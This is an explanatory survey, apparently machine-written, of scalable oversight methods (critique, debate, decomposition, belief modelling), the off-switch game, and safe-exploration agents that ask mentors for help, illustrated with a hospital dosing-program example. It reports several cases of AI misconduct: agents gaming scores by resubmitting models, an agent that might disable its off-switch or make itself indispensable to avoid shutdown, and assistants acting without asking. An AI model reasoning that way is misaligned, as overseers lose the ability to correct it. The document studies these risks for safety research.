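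The shopping and loan experiments support opposite conclusions about hindsight because only the shopping outcome shows the harm. There, the evaluator can tell that the chatbot lied once the television turns out not to have 8K resolution. In the loan test, the measured outcome is a decision that matches the data, and the harm lies in how the agent reached it. Hindsight therefore helps when the evaluator can eventually see the harm, but it can reinforce the harm when the outcome looks good.

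MONA has the opposite weakness because it doesn't discourage a single harmful action that immediately looks good. Telling a shopper that a television has 8K resolution takes only one step, so a MONA agent still benefits if the overseer believes the claim. The harmful shortcut that earned 0.3 in the earlier example would also keep its advantage, since MONA keeps immediate rewards. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and combining MONA with methods that help people judge single steps.

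### What someone has to recognize, and when

Each method moves the moment at which someone has to recognize the harm, and MONA also changes what they have to recognize:

| Method | What someone must recognize | When |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | That the agent's behavior is leading to harm | Before the last chance to prevent it |
| RLHS | The harm in an outcome that a simulator predicted correctly | In training, after the simulated outcome |
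| HiSentinel, adapted to harm | The harm in a real outcome, and the action that led to it | After the recorded run |
| MONA | Whether each step makes sense as part of a plan | In training, without seeing the outcome |

In the earlier example, an agent proposes a normal drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys, and symptoms appear only after the damage. RLHS could teach the agent to propose a lower dose before any patient receives the normal one, but only if the simulator predicts the damage. A monitor like HiSentinel would need records of patients whose kidney damage someone had already traced to the dose. MONA would help little, because proposing a dose is a single step, and a nurse who doesn't notice that the dose conflicts with the kidney results would approve it.

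MONA would be more useful in a case where the agent could make its own record look better by ordering fewer kidney tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, skipping a test could raise the agent's reward weeks later, when the damage is missing from the data used to score the agent. Under MONA, the agent would gain nothing from the better-looking record, so it would learn to skip the test only if doing so earned an immediate reward or seemed sensible to the nurse.

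## Harm beyond the supervisor's expertise and scalable oversight

The nurse who does not see that a normal dose conflicts with her patient's failing kidneys needs help judging the dose. More time would not help her, and she would learn from the outcome too late to protect the patient. *Scalable oversight* is the general name for methods that help people judge AI behavior they could not judge well alone.

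### From costly feedback to judgments people can't make

The term "scalable oversight" first described the problem of training an agent on a goal that takes too much time or effort to check often. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the example of a robot that cleans an office. A person could judge the result by inspecting it for a few hours but lacks the time to do this for every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from signs that are easy to check, such as visible dirt on the floor.

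Most researchers now use "scalable oversight" to mean supervising work that people would struggle to judge even with more time. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask how people can supervise systems that exceed human capabilities. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. The UK government's AI Security Institute partly keeps the older sense, defining the problem in terms of behavior that people can't judge *efficiently*.

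A supervisor can need help recognizing harm long before any system is superhuman, because a harm that is obvious to a pharmacist may not be to someone without that training. For an agent that learns from interventions, scalable oversight aims to raise the recognition rate q for a given kind of harm while the supervisor can still intervene. The false-alarm rate f also has to stay low enough for the agent to do its work.

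### A change to a dosing program

Suppose a hospital uses a program to calculate doses of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. For men, the program estimates kidney function with a standard formula:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

Creatinine is a waste product that laboratories measure in the blood. The program uses an adjusted weight for very heavy patients, because their full weight would make their kidneys look healthier than they are.

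An agent tidying up the code removes the weight adjustment. The tests still pass, because every test patient is of average weight. Suppose a 70-year-old man weighs 140 kilograms and has a creatinine level of 2. His adjusted weight is about 95 kilograms, which gives a clearance of 46. With his full weight, the formula gives 68. If the program halves the dose whenever clearance is below 50, the agent's change doubles this man's dose.

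The supervisor is an IT manager who reads code well but knows no pharmacology. She can see that one weight has replaced another, and the change looks to her like a sensible simplification. She can block it until the program goes live that evening. Suppose that, without help, she would block a change like this 5 percent of the time.

### AI critique

With AI critique, a second model looks for faults in the agent's work:

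1. The helper model reads the change, the tests and the hospital's dosing guide.
2. It lists possible problems, with the line of code and the evidence for each.
3. The manager checks the evidence, in this case the page of the guide on heavy patients.
4. If the criticism holds up, she blocks the change.

Her recognition rate is then

q = a × b + (1 − a) × q₀

where a is the probability that the helper raises the real problem, b is the probability that she accepts the criticism, and q₀ is her recognition rate when the helper doesn't raise it. If a is 0.8, b is 0.7 and q₀ is 0.05, her recognition rate rises from 5 percent to 57 percent.

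The helper has to know the relevant pharmacology or find it in the guide, and the manager has to tell good criticisms from bad ones. If the helper raises twenty problems and nineteen are imaginary, the manager may dismiss the twentieth as well. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to criticize code. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless, so they might help audit silent steps. They sometimes invented faults, though people working with a critic invented fewer than the critic did alone.

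### Debate between two models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. For the dosing program, a debate could run as follows:

1. One model defends the change and points to the passing tests.
2. The other replies that the change overdoses heavy patients with weak kidneys, and gives the 70-year-old man as a case.
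3. The defender has to dispute something specific, so it claims that the full weight is the right one to use.
4. The disagreement now turns on what the dosing guide recommends, and the manager can look that up.

The manager only has to follow the point at which the two models disagree, not the whole argument. This is also why debate is appealing in theory. Irving and colleagues show that a judge with limited computing power who checks a single argument can settle the questions in a class called NP, roughly those with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

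Real debaters are not perfect, so debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood and the dispute ends in something a layperson can check. If the dispute came down to how fat tissue affects creatinine, the manager would be choosing the more convincing speaker. A debater could also spread a false argument over so many steps that its opponent can't find the faulty one.

### Splitting the question into checkable parts

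"Is this change safe?" is too hard for the manager, but she can answer parts of it:

1. Which calculations does the change affect?
2. Which patients would receive a different dose?
3. What does the dosing guide recommend for those patients?
4. Does the new dose match the recommendation?

Models can propose how to split a question into parts and draft the answers, and the manager checks as many as she can. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) built a training method on this idea in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person answers a hard question by delegating its parts to copies of a model, and the model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself.

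Splitting a question into parts works only if the parts cover the whole question and each answer is very reliable. If a question is split into 20 parts and each answer is independently right 98 percent of the time, all 20 are right only 67 percent of the time. Some judgments may also be hard to split, such as whether a whole treatment plan makes sense for a patient with several illnesses.

### Modeling what the supervisor believes

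Lang and Forré's proposed method leaves the manager's judgment as it is and changes how the agent interprets it. When she approves the change, she is approving what she believes it does. A learner with access to her beliefs could therefore attribute her approval to the effects she expects rather than the actual effects.

The earlier work by Lang's group described a belief as a set of probabilities over every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic for people, and assume instead that a person thinks in terms of *features*, such as whether the doses are right. The person gives each feature a value, and then

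true value = Σ (actual strength of the feature) × (its value)

feedback = Σ (strength the person believes it has) × (its value)

Suppose the manager values correct doses at 10 and simpler code at 1:

| | Correct doses | Simpler code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the program alone | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| The change as she sees it | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| The change as it is | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A learner that takes the supervisor's ratings at face value scores changing the program at 11 and leaving it alone at 10, so it learns to make such changes. A learner that knows she believes the doses are still correct after the change can infer from the same ratings that correct doses are worth 10 and simpler code is worth 1. If it also knows that the new doses are wrong, it scores the change at 1 and learns not to make it.

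The ratings have to be varied enough to determine each value separately. If the manager had rated only changes that she thought were both correct and simpler, the learner could infer that the two values add up to 11, but not what each one is. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no such ambiguity remains, and prove that this holds if the person's beliefs about what they have seen span all the combinations of features that can occur. Nobody has a list of the features a real person thinks in, so Lang and Forré also prove that a less exact model is enough, provided it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true one allows. They suggest building this model from large pretrained models. The work is theoretical, with small invented examples and no trained agents.

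### When the helper shares the agent's blind spot

All four methods assume that some model knows about the overdose. Suppose the agent removed the adjustment because it didn't know what the adjustment was for, and the helper doesn't know either:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Critique | The helper's list doesn't mention weight. |
| Debate | The opponent attacks something else, such as the variable names, and loses. |
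| Splitting | Nobody asks about heavy patients, unless a more general question turns them up. |
| Belief modeling | The model of the change lists the doses as correct, as the manager does, so there is nothing to reinterpret. |

In the formula for critique, a is then zero and the manager is back at 5 percent. She may do even worse, because a clean report from the helper is reassuring. The helper misses this kind of fault systematically, so it could catch 80 percent of all planted faults and still catch none of this kind.

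Blind spots like this may become more common. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A hospital could choose a helper from a different developer, but the finding suggests that this provides less independence than it used to.

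Some checks don't depend on what the helper knows. The manager could run the old and new programs on last year's patient records and list everyone whose dose differs. The 140-kilogram man would be on the list even if nobody knew why the adjustment existed, and she could send the list to a pharmacist. This comparison answers the second question in the split above, and is a good reason to prefer parts that a computer can settle by running a program.

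### Help before the action and help for later training

If they are fast enough, critique, debate and splitting can each give the manager a reason to block the change that evening. Her intervention then protects the patient and records a correct label that the agent can learn from. A critique that arrives the next morning can still correct the label, as hindsight feedback can, but by then the program is already giving out doses.

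Belief modeling only helps in this second way. The manager approves the change, the patient receives the double dose, and the agent is less likely to propose something similar next time. That may be enough for a mistake that an agent would repeat thousands of times, doing a little harm each time, but it isn't enough for a single catastrophic action, because the benefit comes only afterward. The method could prevent the harm only if designers collected the feedback in simulations before using the agent on patients.

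Live help also has to fit the time available. A debate of several rounds is practical for a software release but too slow to stop a robot arm moving toward someone's hand.

### Testing help on people who aren't experts

Researchers can't easily test these methods on questions that nobody can answer, so they use questions that some people can. Cotra (2021) proposed this arrangement, which she called *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of the people it assists and that of the experts. For the dosing program, a test might go as follows:

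1. Pharmacists label 100 software changes as harmful or harmless.
2. IT managers judge the changes unaided.
3. Other managers judge them with the help of a model.
4. The researchers compare both groups, and the model alone, with the pharmacists' labels.

The experts take no part until the end. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran an early version in which people chatted with an unreliable model while answering hard exam questions and questions about long texts. People who used the model did better than both the model alone and people without it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had people judge debates about a story that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 88 percent of the time, against 60 percent without a debate. However, these judges lacked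 evidence rather than expertise, and debaters could supply some of that evidence by quoting the story.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate with human judges, some of whom already held mistaken beliefs about COVID-19. Participants judged claims about 10 percentage points more accurately after a debate between two AI advisors than after hearing from one advisor. The gain was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views but only 4.7 for skeptics. Debate may therefore help a supervisor who is confidently wrong less than one who merely doesn't know.

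The way an assistant presents its help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust better matched its accuracy when it showed only search results and evidence. For the IT manager, this favors a helper that opens the right page of the dosing guide over one that labels the change unsafe.

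People in these studies judged statements or finished answers rather than deciding whether to stop an agent while it is working. A test for supervisors would also need to report q and f separately, because a helper that makes people suspicious of everything would raise both.

### Wider gaps in ability

Sandwiching has a ceiling, because it requires experts who know more than the model. To estimate what happens beyond that, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, let weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the weaker player's chance of winning is

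1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player a 9 percent chance. General ability and skill at a particular oversight game are different things, though, so the researchers estimated how one depends on the other. They then calculated the chance of success when a chain of models, each overseeing the next stronger one, spans a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
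|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. They are highest for debate, where the overseer's success depends less on general ability. The overseer fails nine times in ten at finding a hidden fault in code, the game most like the manager's task. These figures are for an opponent that is trying to win, so they are probably too pessimistic for an agent that makes honest mistakes.

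### AI supervisors that intervene live

If a person can't keep up with an agent, a model could supervise it and intervene on its own. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in October 2026 by replaying each run with and without the intervention.

Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, handling refunds and product recalls. The tasks contained traps in which overlooking one fact led to a mistake. For example, an internal memo with a dull title changed the promised delivery dates during a strike, and therefore who was owed compensation. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email to a customer, the supervisor saw the run so far and the action the agent was about to take. It could let the action pass or, at most once per run, replace it with another. It never learned whether the run was heading for failure.

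Because the simulation always responds to the same actions in the same way, the researchers could restore the exact state before an intervention. They then let the same agent carry on five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action. The score is

effect = success rate after the supervisor's action − success rate after the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five replays with the intervention and one of five without it, the intervention's effect is 60 percentage points. The success rate without the intervention is subtracted because agents often recover without help. In a related test, restarting failed runs at a random step with no correction led to success 27.7 percent of the time.

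The test used 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success, and each intervention cost the supervisor 5 points:

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Effect on failing runs | False alarms | Net score, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
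| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run but prevented fewer than half of the failures. In many runs, the supervisor must have acted at the wrong moment, chosen a poor replacement, or fixed only one of several mistakes, so counting interventions would give a misleading recognition rate of close to 100 percent. False alarms did little damage because the agent usually finished the task anyway, but that may not hold where an interruption is itself dangerous.

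A model's ability to explain a failure can be a poor guide to its ability to prevent one. When GPT-6.1 Sol could read a whole run and knew that it had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points, 14.5 more than its live interventions gained on the same 62 runs. In live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or look up an order. The agent still made the later decision itself and could repeat the same mistake. The three other models tested in both roles showed no clear difference between them.

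The results are also encouraging about shared blind spots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs, so as a supervisor it was mostly correcting itself, and it still came second. The agents had failed these tasks repeatedly, so the failures were not just bad luck. The most likely explanation is that the model had the knowledge it needed but had not applied it. The supervisor also reasoned at length before each decision, producing about 8,700 tokens (pieces of words). A second look by the same model can therefore help when the agent has overlooked something, but it would not help with the dosing program if no copy of the model knew why the adjustment was there.

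Canale and Soulis point out that their agents were small models making unintentional mistakes in one simulated business. With 87 runs, the scores are uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test can't show which of the two leading supervisors is better. It does show that models can prevent damage in time when the rules are written down and a program can check the result. The supervisors were at least as capable as most of the agents, so the test provides little evidence about overseeing an agent that knows more than its supervisor.

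### Measurable failures and research judgment

How far people can delegate judgment to AI helpers depends on the kind of question. Two August 2026 studies from Anthropic's fellowship program give very different impressions.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to train bad behavior out of other models. They chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model and sharing their results. The researchers scored each method on each test by the share of the possible improvement it achieved, much like the PGR in the weak-to-strong experiments.

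The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the best of roughly 150 noisy scores tends to be too high.

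In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a behavioral audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which received Anthropic's full alignment training.

A separate monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. The more basic limit is that the agents can't start until someone recognizes a failure and builds a test for it. Chen and colleagues write that the agents have nothing to improve against without benchmarks for new or rare failures. This kind of help also works only through training and doesn't tell a supervisor when to step in.

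*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a question that has no such measurement. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The discussions, together with a filter for strong confidence, raised estimated agreement between researchers from 53 to 68 percent. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points raised it to 77 percent and left 92 pairs.

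The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of these pairs, where guessing would give 50. Baig and colleagues report that almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general agent tests. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points, so the ranking means little.

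Experts can be wrong, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of correctness. A reader on the forum LessWrong also objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor the models enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The models' shortfall may therefore come partly from the test.

For the dosing program, a helper can compare the new doses with a written guide. If the agent had instead proposed a new line of safety research, following the best model's choice between two proposals would lead the manager to agree with the experts only slightly more often than by chance.

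## The argument that intervention-based safety is a stopgap

If AI helpers do little better than guessing on some hard questions, supervisors who rely on them may fall behind the agents they supervise. That worry is part of a larger argument:

1. Interventions prevent, and teach agents to avoid, only the harms that supervisors recognize in time.
2. As AI systems become more capable, supervisors can recognize less of the harm these systems could cause.
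3. Agents that learn from recognized harm do not reliably learn to avoid the rest.
4. Better tools and training will not let supervisors keep up.

The conclusion is that intervention cannot be the lasting basis of safety for capable systems.

### Who holds which part of the argument

Saunders and colleagues doubted that their scheme would scale, mainly because of the human time it takes. One of their examples was Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player can die by walking off a ledge. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. At a tenth of a second per frame, the fastest pace they thought possible, a person would need 116 days without a break to watch them all, or almost a year of eight-hour days.

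They were more confident that people would recognize the harm. They write that human operators watching in real time could have prevented the harm caused by Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted thousands of offensive tweets, and by Facebook's news algorithms, which spread false stories during the 2016 US election. This is plausible for Tay, because anyone can see that a tweet is offensive, but less so for Facebook, where much of the harm may have come from the combined effect of many recommendations that each looked harmless.

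Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the claim that supervisors stop only what they recognize most directly, in a criticism of intervention-based schemes. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, they cite the work of Saunders's group as an example of protection by a human mentor, and warn that a mentor "may not recognize action sequences which lead to critical failure".

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect the problem to grow. Powerful AI systems may know far more than their overseers because they compute faster and have access to more sensors. The claim about generalization resembles Christiano and colleagues' worry that a model trained on cases people understand may learn to predict human beliefs instead of reporting the truth. The closest support for the claim that supervisors won't keep up is Engels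 and colleagues' estimate that oversight succeeds less often as the gap in ability widens.

None of these works combines all four premises. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) come closest to the conclusion in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They want robots to decide for themselves in the long term when to follow orders, but to err on the side of obedience "in the meantime". They give a different reason, which is that a robot that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders.

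### How good a supervisor has to be

The first premise is slightly too strong, because supervisors can also stop actions as a precaution. A supervisor who blocked every action would prevent harms that nobody recognizes, but would also keep the agent from doing anything useful.

The argument also leaves out how bad the missed harm is. Suppose an action gains 1 with probability 0.9 and costs 100 with probability 0.1, while doing nothing is worth 0. Without a supervisor, the action is worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 on average. With a supervisor who has recognition rate q and false-alarm rate f, it is worth

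0.9 × (1 − f) − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 100

With no false alarms, this is better than doing nothing only if q exceeds 0.91. If the penalty for the harm is 10 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.1.

| Cost of the harm | q needed with no false alarms | q needed if half of harmless actions are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.955 |
| 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.9955 |

Participants in the coding study recognized 45 percent of silent defects. With no false alarms, that rate would be good enough here for harms of size up to about 16. A supervisor who is adequate for routine work could therefore be far too unreliable for dangerous work.

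The threshold also depends on how often the agent causes harm. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, acting would still be worthwhile without a supervisor, even with a loss of 100 from each harmful action. So all four premises could be true of an agent whose work is harmless enough that imperfect supervision would always be sufficient.

### When an agent has reason to defer

So far the agent has simply accepted supervision. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when it would want to. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Its incentive to wait is

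Δ = value of waiting − max(value of acting at once, 0)

If the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative. In the example with a cost of 100, waiting is worth 0.9 and acting at once is worth −9.1, so Δ is 0.9. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing from waiting, and if it also assigns some probability to the person deciding wrongly, making the decision itself has a higher expected value.

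Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the effect of human error with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the toddler could not tell when to use it.

A milder version of this problem arises with adults. Suppose the harm costs only 5, so acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Waiting is better only if the harm that the supervisor prevents outweighs the benefit lost to false alarms:

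0.5 × q > 0.9 × f

With q at 0.45, waiting is the better choice only if the false-alarm rate stays below 0.25. If q falls to zero, a false-alarm rate of 0.001 is enough to make waiting the worse choice. So if harm becomes harder to recognize, even an agent that wants to help people may have less reason to let them supervise it.

The model has a more reassuring feature, but it doesn't carry over to unrecognizable harm. The person allows an action of value U with probability

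1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone they are. Mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. With β at 10, the person wrongly allows an action that costs 10 about 27 percent of the time, but one that costs 100 only about once in 22,000 times. This may be a fair description of someone who concentrates harder on important decisions. But for a nurse who doesn't know that weak kidneys make a normal dose dangerous, a fatal overdose is no easier to recognize than a mild one.

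Designers could make the robot more uncertain about what people want, so that it waits more often. But too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their result also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

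### Obeying a person who makes mistakes

Milli and colleagues study a robot that receives an order at every step. It can obey, or it can use all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants and act on the estimate. With a correct model of the person, a robot that acts on its estimate does at least as well on average as one that obeys, and better if the person ever gives a wrong order. Over time it learns to follow only the orders that are right.

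The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, robots with this flaw sometimes did worse than obedient ones. Milli and colleagues propose a partial test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether a model fitted to that order alone would have led it to obey. The answer should nearly always be yes. If it is often no, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying.

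This work supports a gradual move away from obedience, but it doesn't show that a robot could learn to avoid harms its supervisor can't see. The people in the model know what they want and make mistakes at random, so the mistakes average out over many orders. If a supervisor instead makes a systematic mistake, such as always treating a dangerous dose as normal, more orders only make the robot more confident that the dose is normal.

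Letting machines refuse is also risky. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe, but that machines are sometimes wrong too, and operators should not accept a refusal when the machine is wrong.

### What a vigilant supervisor needs to know

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what would guarantee that an agent a person can shut down is beneficial, meaning that its expected value to the person is at least zero. They prove that three conditions are enough:

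- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse on average, given what the person can observe. The agent has to ensure this, for example by not deceiving them.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down does no harm on average. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

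A supervisor can be vigilant without recognizing each harmful action. Suppose one action in ten is harmful and she cannot tell which. If each harmful action causes a loss of 100, she is vigilant if she blocks every action, because allowing them all would give an average of −9.1. If the loss is 5, she is vigilant even if she allows every action, including the harmful ones. The guarantee concerns averages, so it can hold even when harm occurs that nobody ever notices.

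The supervisor does need to know roughly how often actions of this kind are harmful and how much harm they do. The IT manager who approves the change to the dosing program could be vigilant without knowing any pharmacology if she knew that unexplained changes to dose calculations are often dangerous. She can't learn this from her record of interventions, because it leaves out whatever she missed.

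Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their condition is strict, since vigilance has to hold with probability one. The condition also refers to the person's true values. If designers could write those down, they could build an agent that pursued them directly, and would need instructions much less. They suggest that debates between AI advisers, agents that explain the consequences of their plans, and tools for detecting lies might bring people close enough to vigilance in practice.

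Even shutting down a system can be complicated. It may be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and it may achieve nothing if the system is an agent that has handed its work to other agents.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

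| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking the person, even though the two share the same goal and the person is perfectly rational.

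If the assistant could pass on everything it had observed, it could leave every decision to the person without loss. Partial improvements in what the person knows have less predictable effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the person see the full version number instead of only its first digit raised the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant asked less often. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which adding one possible message makes an assistant that always asked almost never ask.

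Giving supervisors better information can therefore improve results while leaving them fewer decisions. It can even make results worse if the supervisor ignores what the assistant's question implies, such as that the code must be modern. The examples are invented and involve a single decision and free human feedback, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur in practice.

### Whether harm outgrows its supervisors

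The premise that supervisors will recognize less of the harm could mean that they will recognize a smaller share of it or that they will miss a larger amount. Suppose an agent commits 200 obvious and 100 subtle harms in 10,000 actions, and a more capable successor commits 10 obvious and 50 subtle ones. The subtle share rises from a third to five sixths, but the number of subtle harms falls by half. More capable agents can also take on more consequential work, so fewer harms could still cause more damage.

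People can check some results no matter how capable the system that produced them is. A proof checker, for example, is a program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. A mathematician can use one to confirm a theorem without following the proof, provided the formal statement matches the theorem they have in mind. The comparison of old and new doses described earlier works similarly.

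These checks weaken the premise for work whose requirements people can state precisely. They are less useful for detecting harm, because someone has to write down what counts as harmful before a program can check for it. A proof that the dosing program always follows its formula would not show that the formula uses the wrong weight. Greater capability may widen the gap most in work such as research strategy or long-term advice, which has no exact specification to check against.

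The mixed generalization results described earlier support only the premise's modest claim that agents don't *reliably* learn to avoid unnoticed harm. Agents can also learn about harm from sources other than interventions. Saunders and colleagues point out that chemists avoid some chemicals that no human has ever been exposed to, and suggest that an agent with a good model of the world could likewise predict a catastrophe it had never caused.

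The claim that better-equipped supervisors won't keep up is a forecast. The experiments on assisted supervisors don't show what will happen when people oversee agents that know more than any expert. They suggest only that supervisors may not keep up, which is still a good reason not to rely on supervisors alone.

### Agents that ask for help

One reply to the argument is that agents shouldn't wait for a supervisor to notice danger. They could ask for help when unsure and otherwise keep to actions they have good reason to think are safe.

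An agent can't safely learn by trial and error when some mistakes are permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 per step, and action b leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out by experiment without risking the trap.

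Kosoy's agent can instead let an adviser choose, and learn from the choice. It keeps a list of possible worlds, each with an account of how the adviser behaves there. The agent takes an action by itself only if the adviser might take it in every world still on the list. Kosoy proves that such an agent needs help fairly rarely. If it plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its number of requests grows only about tenfold. The proof covers only finite numbers of worlds, states and actions.

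Cohen and Hutter design an agent for much more complicated worlds. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a share β of its belief, such as 95 percent.
2. It judges each plan by the expected reward in whichever of these models is worst for that plan, and picks the plan that scores highest.
3. It hands the decision to a mentor if even the best plan scores zero, or if its current beliefs suggest that the mentor might do considerably better.

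Suppose that some event, such as a reactor explosion, has never happened. One of the agent's models matches the real world until the explosion and predicts zero reward forever afterward. As long as that model is among those the agent considers, any plan that would cause the explosion immediately is worth nothing, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the first explosion by itself is at most

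(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability the agent gave that model at the start. If w is one in 1,000, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires β to be at least 0.99999.

This holds even for catastrophes that nobody can describe in advance or recognize when they occur. The mentor only has to avoid causing the catastrophe, and doesn't have to spot the danger in the agent's plans. A nurse might miss the flaw in an elaborate plan for reorganizing a hospital's drug supply, but she would be unlikely to carry out such a plan on her own.

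The agent is an idealization, because the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. It is also cautious about all unprecedented events, good or bad, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent may leave it to the mentor to try a new cure first.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. They measure safety by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.99 percent safe at every step has a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe.

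Even with the similarity assumption, in the worst case an agent provably must either keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern that standard methods can learn, the agent asks less and less often, and its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same idea by having the agent act alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about and ask for help in the others.

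### Advisers who would cause the harm themselves

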